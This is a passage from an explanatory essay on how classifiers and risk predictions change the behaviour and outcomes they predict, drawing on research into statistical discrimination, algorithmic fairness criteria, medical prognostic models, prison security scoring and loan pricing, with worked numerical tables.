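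The Saskatchewan study comes closest to testing the theory directly, because the province's share of the fines changed at the threshold while the law and the police force stayed the same. Houston's voters removed the penalty and Queensland changed the stakes, but neither changed the objective of enforcement. Elzayn and colleagues changed the objective, but only in a calculation of whom the IRS would select. If the IRS actually changed its objective, the returns themselves would probably change too, since business owners who expected more audits might declare more income, and people who expected fewer might take less care.

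The evidence tells us more about how people would respond to a statistical classifier than about how its designer would behave. A driver has much the same reason to slow down whether an officer, a camera or an algorithm decides on the fine, provided the driver has some idea of what triggers it. In the theory, the designer knows how everyone will respond and calculates the best possible rule, whereas a Massachusetts town that needed money got its officers to give fewer warnings, and Chicago didn't notice that a detector was broken. An algorithm trained to maximise revenue might optimise for it much more thoroughly than either government did, so these studies could understate the effect of a revenue objective in an automated system.

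None of the studies found, or tested for, a rule that penalises good behaviour, as a negative threshold does, and traffic law would hardly allow one. They did find that people have more options than the basic model includes. Drivers in Queensland could blame someone else, and drivers in Houston could brake too hard. Some may also have avoided the cameras. Gallagher and Fisher estimate that traffic at Houston's camera intersections rose by between 0% and 18% after the ban, though none of these estimates was statistically significant. If drivers had been taking other routes, the cameras moved some of the risk to intersections without cameras.

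## How do classifiers create or widen inequality between groups?

The IRS did not record taxpayers' race, but it audited Black taxpayers more often than others because of the kind of error it had chosen to look for. A classifier can also widen the gap between two groups by changing what their members do. Most research on algorithmic fairness leaves this out because, as Patty and Penn explain in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, it usually takes traits such as skill as given and asks how a rule should sort people. Economists who study statistical discrimination, in which employers use group membership to judge applicants they know little about, often treat skill as something people choose to acquire. On that view, the number of skilled applicants an employer finds depends partly on its own hiring rule.

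### How a low expectation confirms itself

*Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) showed that two groups with identical abilities can end up with very different qualifications because employers expect them to. In its model, workers first decide whether to invest in becoming qualified. Employers then see each worker's group and a noisy signal, such as a test score. An employer that expects few members of a group to be qualified needs a high score to be convinced, so it sets a strict standard for that group. Few members can expect to meet the standard, so few invest in becoming qualified.

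Suppose a job is worth 5 to an applicant, and the cost of qualifying averages 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Signals average 1 for qualified applicants and 0 for the rest, with a standard deviation of 1. Employers hire anyone who is more likely than not to be qualified. If they believe that a share q of a group is qualified, they will hire members of that group whose signals are at least

0.5 + ln((1 − q)/q).

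The table shows how many people find it worth qualifying under different beliefs.

| Share that employers think is qualified | Cutoff | Chance of a job if qualified | Chance if not | Value of qualifying | Share who qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 5.3 | Almost none | Almost none | 0.00 | 1% |
| 10% | 2.7 | 4% | Under 1% | 0.21 | 2% |
| 19.7% | 1.9 | 18% | 3% | 0.77 | 20% |
| 30% | 1.3 | 36% | 9% | 1.38 | 64% |
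| 68.7% | −0.3 | 90% | 61% | 1.44 | 69% |

Employers turn out to be right if they believe that 0.8%, 19.7% or 68.7% of a group is qualified. They could therefore believe that about 1% of one group and 69% of the other are qualified, and be right about both, even though the groups started out identical. Coate and Loury point out that it would be a mistake to blame the resulting inequality on inherent limitations of the less qualified group.

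The beliefs employers settle on depend on how they revise them. Suppose that each year they close a fifth of the gap between what they believed and what they found. Any belief that starts below 19.7% then falls to about 1%, and any that starts above 19.7% moves to about 69%. A difference between 19% and 21% in employers' initial beliefs is therefore enough to separate the groups permanently.

Faster learning makes the outcome worse in this example. If employers start by believing that 70% of applicants are qualified, and then assume that each year's applicants will be exactly like last year's, the share who qualify is 64%, then 82%, 15%, 8% and finally 1%. The share falls from 82% to 15% because employers who expect 82% of applicants to be qualified hire so freely that applicants gain little by qualifying. Coate and Loury's test of stability assumes that employers revise their beliefs this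 completely, and the 69% outcome fails that test.

Employers also lose from the low outcome, since they have fewer qualified people to hire. But a single small employer can't fix the problem, because workers decide whether to qualify before they know which employer they will meet. An employer that dominated the market could announce a cutoff and keep to it. In this example, its best cutoff would be about 0.2, and 90% of each group would then qualify.

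### Cashiers and biased managers

*Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2016) presents evidence from a French supermarket chain that a manager's attitude can change how well minority employees work. The researchers followed new cashiers on six-month trial contracts at 34 stores, according to *Managers' Bias and Workers' Job Performance* (2017), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. They measured managers' bias with an implicit association test, which infers attitudes from how quickly people sort names or faces together with words.

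Cashiers worked under different managers on different days, on a nearly random schedule, so Glover and colleagues could compare the same cashier's work under more and less biased managers. On days with biased managers, minority cashiers were absent more often, spent less time at work, scanned items more slowly and took longer between customers. Majority cashiers showed no such pattern. This was probably because biased managers interacted less with minority cashiers, who then made less effort.

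Glover and colleagues found that minority and majority cashiers performed about equally well over all their shifts, but that minority cashiers did significantly better than majority ones on days with unbiased managers. A company that compared only the overall averages would have missed this difference. One possible explanation is that the chain had held minority applicants to a higher standard when hiring, as employers with low expectations do in Coate and Loury's model.

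The study is good evidence that bias can lower the performance of the workers it is directed at, which then makes the bias seem justified to the manager. It doesn't test the rest of Coate and Loury's theory. Workers in their model decide whether to acquire a skill, while the cashiers already had their jobs and changed how hard they worked from day to day.

### Can affirmative action break the pattern?

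A government could end the discrimination in the model by making employers apply the same standard to both groups, but it would need to see everything employers see about each applicant. Coate and Loury therefore study a rule that a government can check, which requires employers to give good jobs to the same share of each group.

This works if lowering a group's standard always increases the share of the group that gets hired, even though a lower standard can also lead fewer people to qualify. In that case, employers can hire both groups at the same rate only by holding them to the same standard. Both groups then have the same reason to qualify, and the government can later drop the policy without bringing the stereotype back. The example above narrowly meets this condition. Even so, the groups could end up equal with 69% of each qualifying or with 1% of each. Coate and Loury warn that the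 policy could lower employers' opinion of the favoured group instead of raising their opinion of the other.

The policy can fail if people's costs are more alike. Suppose the standard deviation of costs is 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the disfavoured group is a small minority. Before the policy, 71% of the majority qualify and 84% get jobs, while almost nobody in the minority gets one. To hire 84% of the minority as well, employers may lower its cutoff to about −1. Minority applicants then have a 98% chance of a job if they qualify and an 84% chance if they don't. Qualifying is worth only 0.7 to them but costs 1.2 on average, so only 2% do it. Employers still believe, correctly, that almost nobody in the minority is qualified, and the minority would lose its jobs if the policy ended.

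Coate and Loury say employers in this situation "patronize" the group. They suggest that rewarding workers directly for their advancement would be more reliable, since it would increase the incentive to qualify.

Laboratory results are mixed. In *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007) easily reproduced the good outcome but not the patronising one, because their subjects invested in qualifications more than the model predicts. In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018) created statistical discrimination between groups of subjects, then paid firms a subsidy for hiring from the disfavoured group. The subsidies nearly eliminated discriminatory hiring while they were in place, and their size and duration made little difference. After they ended, discrimination returned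 to its initial level, although the benefits of long-running subsidies lasted somewhat longer.

### One objective, opposite incentives

Penn and Patty describe how inequality can also arise when nobody holds a self-confirming belief. A single designer wants accurate labels and commits to the most accurate rule for each of two groups. One group is the population in Penn's example from earlier sections. The other has the same stakes and signal quality, but its members find it slightly easier to comply.

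| | Lower-cost group | Higher-cost group |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of complying | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Share who comply without an incentive | 31% | 23% |
| Who gets the favourable label | Signals above −0.2 | Signals below −1.4 |
| Share who comply under the rule | 85% | 13% |
| Correct labels | 81% | 80% |
| Chance of the favourable label for compliers | 88% | 1% |
| Chance for non-compliers | 58% | 8% |

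The classifier widens the gap in compliance between the groups from 8 percentage points to 72. It encourages the group that was already more likely to comply and uses a negative threshold to discourage the other. An auditor who compared only accuracy could miss the problem, because the groups differ by only about a point, but comparing their chances of a favourable label would reveal it immediately.

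In this example, the designer has to be able to tell the groups apart. If the groups are the same size and the law requires one rule for everyone, the most accurate cutoff is about −0.15. Then 86% of the lower-cost group and 80% of the higher-cost group comply, and the designer loses less than one percentage point of accuracy. But if the higher-cost group made up more than about 86% of the population, the most accurate common rule would be a negative threshold, which would discourage both groups from complying.

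The result also depends on whether the designer can commit to the announced rule. If people can't rely on that commitment, 74% of the lower-cost group and 71% of the higher-cost group comply, and the gap is smaller than it would be without a classifier. In Coate and Loury's model, by contrast, employers get stuck with a stereotype only if they can't commit. A regulator who wants to prevent inequality therefore needs to know which situation applies. A firm that announces its rule and sticks to it could avoid a self-confirming stereotype, but it could also carry out Penn and Patty's discouraging rule.

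### A rule that ignores how groups differ

A designer who wants as much compliance as possible has no reason to treat these two groups differently. *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) proves this in a model of crime, where the classifier decides who is guilty. A group's compliance depends on its costs and on the incentive gap, but it rises with the gap whatever the costs are, so the designer should make the gap as wide as possible for each group.

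The rule that does this gives the favourable label to any signal that a complier is at least as likely as a non-complier to produce, so it doesn't depend on costs. If the signal works equally well for both groups, they get the same cutoff and therefore the same true and false positive rates. For Penn and Patty's two groups, the cutoff would be 0.5, and 92% of one group and 88% of the other would comply.

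Many designers would instead apply the same standard of proof to everyone, giving the favourable label to anyone whose probability of having complied is above some fixed level. Jung and colleagues note that this policy best reduces errors when behaviour is fixed. But that probability depends on the group's compliance rate as well as the signal, so the groups have different cutoffs. The next table compares the two approaches for group A, with an average cost of 0.75, and group B, with an average cost of 2. The standard of proof is a probability of 50%, and people correctly anticipate the cutoffs.

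| | A, same cutoff | B, same cutoff | A, same standard of proof | B, same standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.7 |
| Share who comply | 88% | 47% | 71% | 45% |
| True positive rate | 69% | 69% | 92% | 62% |
| False positive rate | 31% | 31% | 66% | 25% |
| Favourable labels that are correct | 94% | 66% | 78% | 68% |

Both groups comply less under the common standard of proof, because members of group A can rely on their group's good record and members of group B have to overcome a bad one. Jung and colleagues explain that a group's record is informative but outside any one member's control, so using it only distorts the incentive to comply. Group B could do much worse than the table shows, because a compliance rate of about 2% would also be self-confirming under that standard, as in Coate and Loury's model.

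### Why the usual fairness criteria conflict

The same cutoff gives the two groups equal error rates, but a favourable label is correct 94% of the time in group A and only 66% of the time in group B. It therefore satisfies one common definition of fairness and violates another:

- *Error-rate balance* requires the true and false positive rates to be the same for each group.
- *Predictive parity* requires favourable labels to be correct equally often in each group. It is closely related to calibration within each group.

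If p is the share of a group that complies, the share of its favourable labels that are correct is

p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

Suppose a classifier uses an informative but imperfect signal to predict who complies, and its error rates are the same for two groups. Among people who receive the same classification, the share who comply is then higher in the group with more compliance. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, and separately Chouldechova, proved that when compliance rates differ, a classifier generally can't satisfy both kinds of fairness criteria, those that equalize error rates and those that require the same classification to imply the same chance of compliance in each group.

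The conflict between equal error rates and predictive parity became well known through COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was much more likely to wrongly flag Black defendants as high-risk than white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that its predictions satisfied predictive parity. Jung and colleagues argue that the choice between the two criteria depends on whether people respond to the classifier. If they do, and the aim is to reduce crime, equal error rates fit that aim, but predictive parity generally doesn't.

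### Criteria that take behaviour into account

Penn and Patty propose a criterion called *aligned incentives*, which requires that a classifier not make any group comply less than it would without one. The accuracy designer's rule for the higher-cost group fails this test. In a summary of their article on classification and social outcomes, they use the same name for a different requirement, that a classifier give different groups similar incentives. A rule that encouraged one group strongly and another slightly would meet only the first requirement, while a rule that discouraged both groups equally would meet only the second.

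Because compliance responds to incentives, a designer can also escape the conflict between error-rate balance and predictive parity by getting both groups to comply at the same rate. Penn and Patty prove that this is always possible, without discouraging either group, if the designer can attach different stakes to the same label. In some cases equal stakes are enough. Their examples all start from groups X and Y with different costs:

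| Average cost (standard deviation) | Comply without an incentive | What equalises compliance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: 0 (1); Y: 1 (1) | X 50%, Y 16% | Higher stakes for Y | 50% in both |
| X: 0 (2); Y: 1 (1) | X 50%, Y 16% | Equal, high stakes | 84% in both |
| X: 0 (2); Y: −1 (1) | X 50%, Y 84% | Equal stakes that penalise compliance | 16% in both |

In the first example, complying is harder for Y throughout, so any positive incentive that both groups share leaves Y behind. In the second, the difficulty varies more within X, which has more people who would comply anyway but also more who are very hard to persuade, so a strong enough incentive lets Y catch up. In the third, a shared incentive can make the groups equal only by discouraging both.

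Unequal stakes would be hard to defend in many settings. If the label is a speeding fine, one group would pay more than the other for the same offence. Penn and Patty don't recommend this; they use their mechanism to prove that the criteria can be satisfied at the same time. They compare unequal stakes to income-scaled penalties, but those depend on income and not directly on race or sex.

All the criteria so far describe labels or incentives. Patty and Penn (2023) also consider two based on individual welfare, meaning how well off the classifier leaves each person. The first, *envy freeness*, generally means in economics that nobody would prefer someone else's treatment to their own. They find that it is equivalent to error-rate balance under certain conditions, and that the second, *prejudice freeness*, is equivalent to predictive parity under suitable conditions. These conditions matter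 because a classifier can have equal error rates without leaving people equally well off. In the table comparing groups A and B, for example, both face the same chances under the same cutoff, but complying is a greater burden for members of B.

### When a fairness rule leaves a group worse off

A bank might try to help a disadvantaged group by lending to the same share of each group, a rule known as *demographic parity*. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) examines whether rules like this benefit the group over time. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score, and defaulting lowers it. According to *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019), the rule may force the bank to lend to people who are likely to default, and their defaults then lower the group's average credit score.

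Suppose a repaid loan raises a borrower's score by 50 points and a default lowers it by 100. A loan then raises the borrower's score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. The bank gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so on its own it would lend only to people whose chance of repaying is above 80%. The disadvantaged group has 100 people, of whom 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 75% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. The bank lends first to those most likely to repay.

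| Share of the group that gets a loan | Average change in the whole group's scores |
|---|---|
| 20% (the bank's own choice) | +7 |
| 40% | +9.5 |
| 60% | +4.5 |
| 80% | −0.5 |

If the bank lends to 40% of the other group, demographic parity helps the disadvantaged group. If it lends to 60% of the other group, the disadvantaged group's scores still rise, but by less than they would without the rule. If it lends to 80%, the disadvantaged group's scores fall. Jung and colleagues describe two 2019 papers that similarly conclude that many common fairness rules can have good or bad long-run effects, depending on how decisions change the people in each group.

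The scores don't capture everything that matters to a borrower. A loan might pay for a car that someone needs to get to work, so a group could benefit from more lending even as its average score fell. But the example shows that checking whether the bank follows demographic parity doesn't tell a regulator whether the rule helps.

### Should error rates be equal?

Jung and colleagues make a strong case for error-rate balance where people choose their behaviour and the signal is equally good for every group. Under those conditions, the policy that minimises crime also balances error rates, so society doesn't have to trade fairness against safety. Error-rate balance is also easier to check than a common standard of proof, because error rates are simple averages. To test for a common standard, a regulator has to find the people who only just got each label and compare how they turned out, which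 is difficult if the decision-maker saw something that the records leave out, such as a suspect's demeanour. To calculate error rates, the regulator still has to know who really complied, which is often the hardest thing to learn about crime or tax evasion.

Jung and colleagues also show that the court should still give both groups the same error rates among the people the police search, even if the police search the groups at different rates and care only about making successful searches.

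The case for equalising error rates is much weaker if the signal is noisier for one group. Suppose two groups have the same average cost of complying, 0.75, but the signal's standard deviation is 1 for one group and 2 for the other. Under the rule that maximises compliance, 88% of the well-measured group and 59% of the poorly measured group comply. No rule can give the poorly measured group a stronger incentive to comply, so the designer can equalise error rates only by making more mistakes about the well-measured group. At best, compliance would then fall to 59% in the well-measured group and stay at 59% in the other.

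Equal error rates also don't show that a rule is good. A city that fines every driver has the same error rates for every group, and so does one that applies the same negative threshold to everyone. The criterion works better as a warning sign than as a target. A large difference in error rates is a reason to look for a stereotype, a poor signal or a rule that discourages one group, and each needs a different remedy.

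Narayanan (2026) takes a similar view in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* He considers error rates meaningful but says that fairness metrics are at best diagnostics, and that designers should never treat them as constraints to satisfy. He also thinks they direct attention to too narrow a question. COMPAS had nearly twice the false positive rate for Black defendants as for white ones, but even with equal rates, people could have objected to jailing anyone for a crime they had not yet committed. The incentive argument for equal error rates doesn't settle that objection. It also applies poorly to some of the information such tools use, because Penn and Patty say that their model doesn't fit past behaviour, such as a defendant's criminal history.

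A disparity in labels doesn't by itself show whether a classifier harms the group it labels more often. Patty and Penn cite a ProPublica study of Chicago's traffic cameras, which found that in 2020 households in majority-Black ZIP codes received tickets at more than three times the rate of those in majority-white areas. Black Chicagoans were also twice as likely as white Chicagoans to die in a traffic accident in 2017. If the cameras prevent crashes, removing them to equalise tickets could lead to more deaths in the neighbourhoods that pay the most fines. But the Houston results suggest that the cameras may not prevent crashes, in which case those neighbourhoods pay the fines without becoming safer.

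In Narayanan's example of automated hiring, the inequality is between applicants who face a classifier and those who don't, so comparing groups within one classifier cannot detect it. Journalists who tested Retorio, a video-interview tool, found that it gave the same video a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. An applicant who knew this would have a reason to add a bookshelf, but not to learn the job. Narayanan points out that employers mostly use such tools to screen people for low-paid work in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the software engineers and psychologists who build them.

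## How can the treatment that follows a label make the label come true?

Much of the inequality in the previous section arises because people anticipate a classifier and act accordingly. A label can also come true through the treatment that follows it, even if the person knows nothing about the classifier. For example, a patient in a coma can't respond to incentives, but the treatment that follows a prediction may determine whether the patient lives.

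### A model that harms patients and still ranks them well

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects, so it decides to treat only those it expects to live longest. Its model predicts survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now gives it only to patients it doesn't help.

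Researchers often judge such models by the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a model ranks people by risk. Among all pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the AUC is the share in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died, with ties counting as half. A model that ranks every pair correctly scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5.

Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones, and 40 of the first group and 20 of the second die within six months. A model built from these records predicts a 40% risk of death for patients with fast-growing tumours and 20% for those with slow-growing ones. The hospital then stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, and deaths among them rise to 70 in 100.

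| | Hospital treats everyone | Hospital treats only slow-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, fast-growing tumours | 40 | 70 |
| Deaths, slow-growing tumours | 20 | 20 |
| Pairs of one death and one survivor | 8,400 | 9,900 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3,200 | 5,600 |
| Tied pairs | 4,000 | 3,700 |
| Pairs in the wrong order | 1,200 | 600 |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Thirty more people die and the model's AUC rises, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model works even better in practice than in testing.

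Van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated harmful models whose AUC rose, in some cases by more than 0.1, without assuming extreme treatment effects. They don't report a real hospital where this happened, but doctors do use predictions in this way. In small cell lung cancer, prognostic scores such as the Manchester score are meant to stop doctors from overtreating patients with poor prospects.

A rising AUC isn't always bad news. It means that the two groups' outcomes have moved further apart, and whether that is good depends on which group's treatment changed:

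| Old policy | Policy with the model | What a rise in AUC means |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients with good prospects | Harm: patients with poor prospects do worse without treatment |
| Treat nobody | Treat only patients with good prospects | Benefit: patients with good prospects do better with treatment |
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients with poor prospects | Benefit: patients with good prospects do better without treatment |
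| Treat nobody | Treat only patients with poor prospects | Harm: patients with poor prospects do worse with treatment |

A fall in AUC means the opposite in each row. These rules hold only if there are two groups of patients, the old policy treated everyone alike, and the mix of patients stays the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend them only for checking afterwards whether a hospital did harm by using a model it hadn't properly tested.

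### What calibration can and can't reveal

Checking calibration would have revealed the hospital's mistake, because the model predicted that 40% of the first group would die and 70% did. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, researchers check calibration much less often than ranking. But a model also loses its calibration when people use it to improve outcomes. If the hospital had used the predictions to give the first group better care, and deaths there had fallen to 25, the 40% prediction would also have been wrong.

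Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version of this. A model whose predictions match the old records will still match outcomes after deployment only if, for each group, the treatment stays the same or the change in treatment doesn't affect the outcome. The model predicts each group's death rate under the old policy, so any change in that rate makes the prediction wrong. They conclude that a model well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for deciding on treatment.

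"Useless" is a little too strong. The centre in their example wanted to spare patients side effects. If it had withdrawn radiotherapy from patients who gained nothing from it, survival would have stayed the same and the model would have remained calibrated, but those patients would have been better off. The theorem shows only that such a model hasn't changed the outcome it predicts, and even that depends on the assumption of two groups. When different kinds of patients share the same predicted risk, a model can stay calibrated while ten more of one kind die and ten fewer of another.

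Regulators may be tracking the wrong measures of medical AI. Van Amsterdam and colleagues find that American and European guidance calls for monitoring after deployment but focuses that monitoring on predictive performance.

### Mistakes that leave no trace

In the radiotherapy example, the hospital at least had records of how patients did with treatment, but sometimes there is nothing to compare with. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, discuss patients in a coma whose doctors predict a poor outcome and therefore withdraw life-sustaining treatment. Suppose doctors do this for 100 patients, and all of them die. Perhaps none would have recovered with continued treatment, or perhaps ten would have, in which case the doctors made ten fatal errors. Either way, the records show 100 correct predictions.

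*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) calls a prophecy *transformative* if it changes the outcome and *operative* if it changes only how the outcome comes about. Biggs's test from the first section asks whether the outcome would have been different if the belief alone had been different, so it counts only transformative cases. The article also includes operative cases because both kinds stop doctors from learning. A doctor who withdraws treatment from a patient who would have died anyway gets no evidence that the prediction was right.

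*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives an example in which the missing evidence matters more over time. ECMO is a form of life support in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood. Suppose a hospital refuses it to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the model puts stem-cell transplant recipients below that threshold, they no longer get ECMO, and their survival may worsen. Meanwhile, the technology may improve enough to save some of them, but the hospital won't find out because it no longer treats them with it.

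As a partial remedy, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) proposes giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. Hospitals could also learn from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. But doctors may have persisted with those patients because they looked stronger than their records suggested, which would make the treatment seem more effective than it is for everyone else.

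### Prison security levels

Prisons offer evidence of how the treatment attached to a label affects people, because many use a points score to decide how secure a prison each inmate needs. Gaes and Camp (2009), in *Unintended Consequences*, used an experiment in California. Between November 1998 and April 1999, the state randomly assigned new inmates to either its old scoring system or a new one. The two systems usually agreed, but for 561 inmates the old one recommended Level I, the least secure of four levels, and the new one recommended Level III. Chance therefore decided which kind of prison these inmates went to.

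After release, the inmates from Level III returned to prison at a 31% higher rate. Gaes and Camp conclude that a prison system can assess risk properly and still make inmates more likely to come back.

Roodman (2017), in *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, a review for the funder Open Philanthropy, finds a problem with this result. The Level III group served 16.3 months on average and the Level I group served 23. The Level III group served less time but in harsher conditions, so it isn't clear which group was punished more, or whether the conditions or the length of stay made the difference. Roodman can't tell how the gap in time served arose. It could be chance, or parole boards might have released Level III inmates earlier because their prisons were tougher.

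In *Does Prison Harden Inmates?*, Chen and Shapiro (2006) studied American federal prisons, which usually sent inmates with up to 6 points to minimum security and those with 7 to 9 points to low security, the next level up. Inmates just above and just below the cutoff should be much alike. They estimated that scoring just above the cutoff roughly doubled the rate at which inmates were rearrested in the three years after release.

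The estimate is imprecise. When Chen and Shapiro allowed for differences in inmates' backgrounds, the increase fell to about 50% and was no longer statistically significant. Very few inmates were right at the line. In Roodman's table of the results, police rearrested 10 of the 44 inmates with 6 points and 11 of the 32 with 7 within a year. But Chen and Shapiro also looked at inmates in prison medical facilities, where the score didn't determine housing, and found no such jump. Roodman thinks their result is more likely right than wrong.

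The scores predict misconduct inside prison, but both studies found an effect on crime after release, so neither shows a prediction fulfilling itself in the strict sense. The evidence on misconduct is mixed. Gaes and Camp cite research in which higher security led to more misconduct. But Tahamont (2019), using records of about 60,000 California inmates, found that those placed in Level II were about 11 percentage points more likely to be written up for breaking rules than those placed in the stricter Level III. Almost all of the difference came from minor offences such as bartering and gambling. A strict placement might therefore make the score's prediction less likely to come true and still lead to more crime after release.

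If harsher prisons have this effect because inmates learn crime from each other, then moving someone to a more secure prison gives that person worse company but slightly improves the company of the inmates already there. Chen and Shapiro point out that total reoffending might then not change.

A harsh prison can also deter people who have never been inside one, which is the anticipation effect from earlier sections. Chen and Shapiro used another study's estimate of deterrence to calculate roughly that moving all minimum-security inmates up a level would prevent about 33 crimes per 100,000 people through deterrence and add about 56 through reoffending. They see some reason to doubt this comparison because the other study found that harsh conditions continue to reduce crime in later years, when reoffending should have started to push it up.

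### Do courtroom risk scores produce the crime they predict?

COMPAS and similar tools predict reoffending, so a harsh response to a high score could directly cause the outcome they predict. In *Making a Murderer*, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2024) imagine Tyler, an 18-year-old with no criminal record who is facing a drug charge. A tool rates Tyler as high-risk, so the judge imposes five years in prison instead of probation. Another inmate extorts money from Tyler, who joins a gang for protection and kills someone in a robbery within six months of release. The prediction came true, but Tyler might never have met the gang if the judge had granted probation.

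The argument requires that risk scores affect sentences. In the case of Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin court named the COMPAS assessment among its reasons for ruling out probation, but later said it would have passed the same sentence without considering the score. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen reply that the court should also have asked whether it would have passed the same sentence if the score had been *different*. The argument also requires that prison makes people more likely to reoffend, for example by cutting them off from family and making it harder to find work.

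If both links hold, past sentencing can also turn an irrelevant trait into a good predictor. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen give the example of judges who wrongly believe that men are more likely to reoffend. Suppose that men and women alike have a 50% chance of reoffending after prison and a 30% chance after probation, and that judges imprison 80 of 100 men but only 20 of 100 women. On average, 46 of the men and 34 of the women would then reoffend.

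| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| In prison | 80 | 20 |
| On probation | 20 | 80 |
| Reoffend after prison | 40 | 10 |
| Reoffend after probation | 6 | 24 |
| Total who reoffend | 46 | 34 |

A tool built from these records would rate men as riskier and pass a test against other records from the same courts. But comparing men and women who got the same sentence would show that sex makes no difference. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen know of no risk tool whose developers separated these effects. COMPAS drew heavily on an older score whose designers acknowledged that it ignored any effect of the sentence.

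The argument's main weakness is that it doesn't compare the tools with judges deciding alone. Judges without risk scores also have to guess who will reoffend, and might imprison more people. Suppose they would imprison 400 of 1,000 defendants, but after seeing a tool's scores they release 100 of those and imprison 50 others. With the same reoffending rates as above, prison causes 10 of the 50 to reoffend, as the tool predicted. But release keeps 20 of the 100 from reoffending, so the tool reduces the number of reoffenders by 10. Risk tools could therefore prevent crime even if Tyler's story is true in many cases.

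Khosrowi and van Basshuysen accept that tools could have such benefits, and they don't call for a moratorium. They describe their argument as a "proof-of-concept" and identify no actual case. The studies they cite suggest that judges use scores more to be lenient with low-risk defendants than to be harsh with high-risk ones, which supports the objection. But judges often depart from the tools' recommendations, and the tools have frequently failed to reduce imprisonment as their supporters hoped.

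The second link is uncertain too. Roodman reanalysed eight studies of imprisonment and crime and found significant problems in seven. Roodman estimates that imprisoning fewer people in the United States would leave crime outside prison about the same, because prison prevents crime while people are inside but increases it by a similar amount afterwards. In one set of drug cases from Washington, DC, longer sentences seemed to lower rearrests in the first year after the court's decision and raise them after two years, although the overall effect wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero. If that pattern is real, a high-risk label that leads to prison could look wrong in a short follow-up but turn out to look right if the follow-up continues for longer.

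The argument is stronger as a criticism of how developers test these tools. A tool's accuracy on past records can't show whether defendants reoffended because of who they were or because of the sentences they got. None of this shows whether the tools cause more crime than they prevent.

### Does a higher interest rate cause default?

Borrowers whom a bank charges higher rates default more often, but the bank charges them more because it expects them to default. Testing whether the higher rate itself causes defaults requires giving similar borrowers different rates. A large bank in Mexico did this by assigning rates at random between 2007 and 2009. The trial covered 144,000 clients who were new to banking, according to J-PAL's *Expanding Financial Access Via Credit Cards*.

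The 2025 revision of *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2018) reports that 19% of borrowers defaulted during the 26-month experiment. Cutting the interest rate by 30 percentage points lowered default by 2.5 percentage points but had no effect on the newest borrowers.

Higher rates cause some defaults, but the effect is small for such a large change in price. Among 1,000 borrowers, a 30-point surcharge would cause about 25 extra defaults. If the effect is proportional, a 10-point surcharge would cause about 8. In the lending example from the first section, the higher rate caused 3 of 22 borrowers to default, or about 136 per 1,000. The Mexican figures suggest that a bank's pricing usually accounts for much less of the difference between its safe and risky customers than it does in that example.

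These results may not apply to other kinds of credit. The trial tested a credit card, and a higher rate on a mortgage could add far more to a household's monthly payments. The result for the newest borrowers is also hard to generalise, but it is some evidence against the self-fulfilling account, because lenders know least about these customers and rely most on guesswork when pricing their loans.

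### Warnings that succeed and look like errors

Like the school dropout warnings in the first section, a hospital's predictions of early readmission can look like errors when they succeed. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes a high-risk prediction that triggers follow-up care, which prevents the readmission.

Suppose a hospital has 100 high-risk patients, of whom 40 would normally return, and 100 low-risk patients, of whom 20 would. These are the same numbers as in the cancer example, so the model again starts with an AUC of 0.62. The hospital then gives the high-risk group extra care at home.

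| High-risk patients who return | Low-risk patients who return | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (no extra care) | 20 | 0.62 |
| 25 | 20 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.40 |

In the last row, the care prevents 30 readmissions, and the model ranks patients worse than chance. A hospital that retires any model with a low AUC would retire this one, stop the extra care and see readmissions rise again. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such cases "beneficial self-defeating". They don't suggest that a low AUC is a good sign in itself, since a model with a low AUC may never have worked well at that hospital.

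### Predicting the outcome under each treatment

The single risk figure in these examples combines what a person is like with what others did about it. The usual remedy is the one from the Covid example in the first section, which is to predict a separate outcome for each possible response. In the cancer example, suppose that 25 of the patients with slow-growing tumours would die without radiotherapy. A model that gave both figures for each group would show the following:

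| | Deaths per 100 with treatment | Deaths per 100 without | Deaths that treatment prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing tumours | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| Slow-growing tumours | 20 | 25 | 5 |

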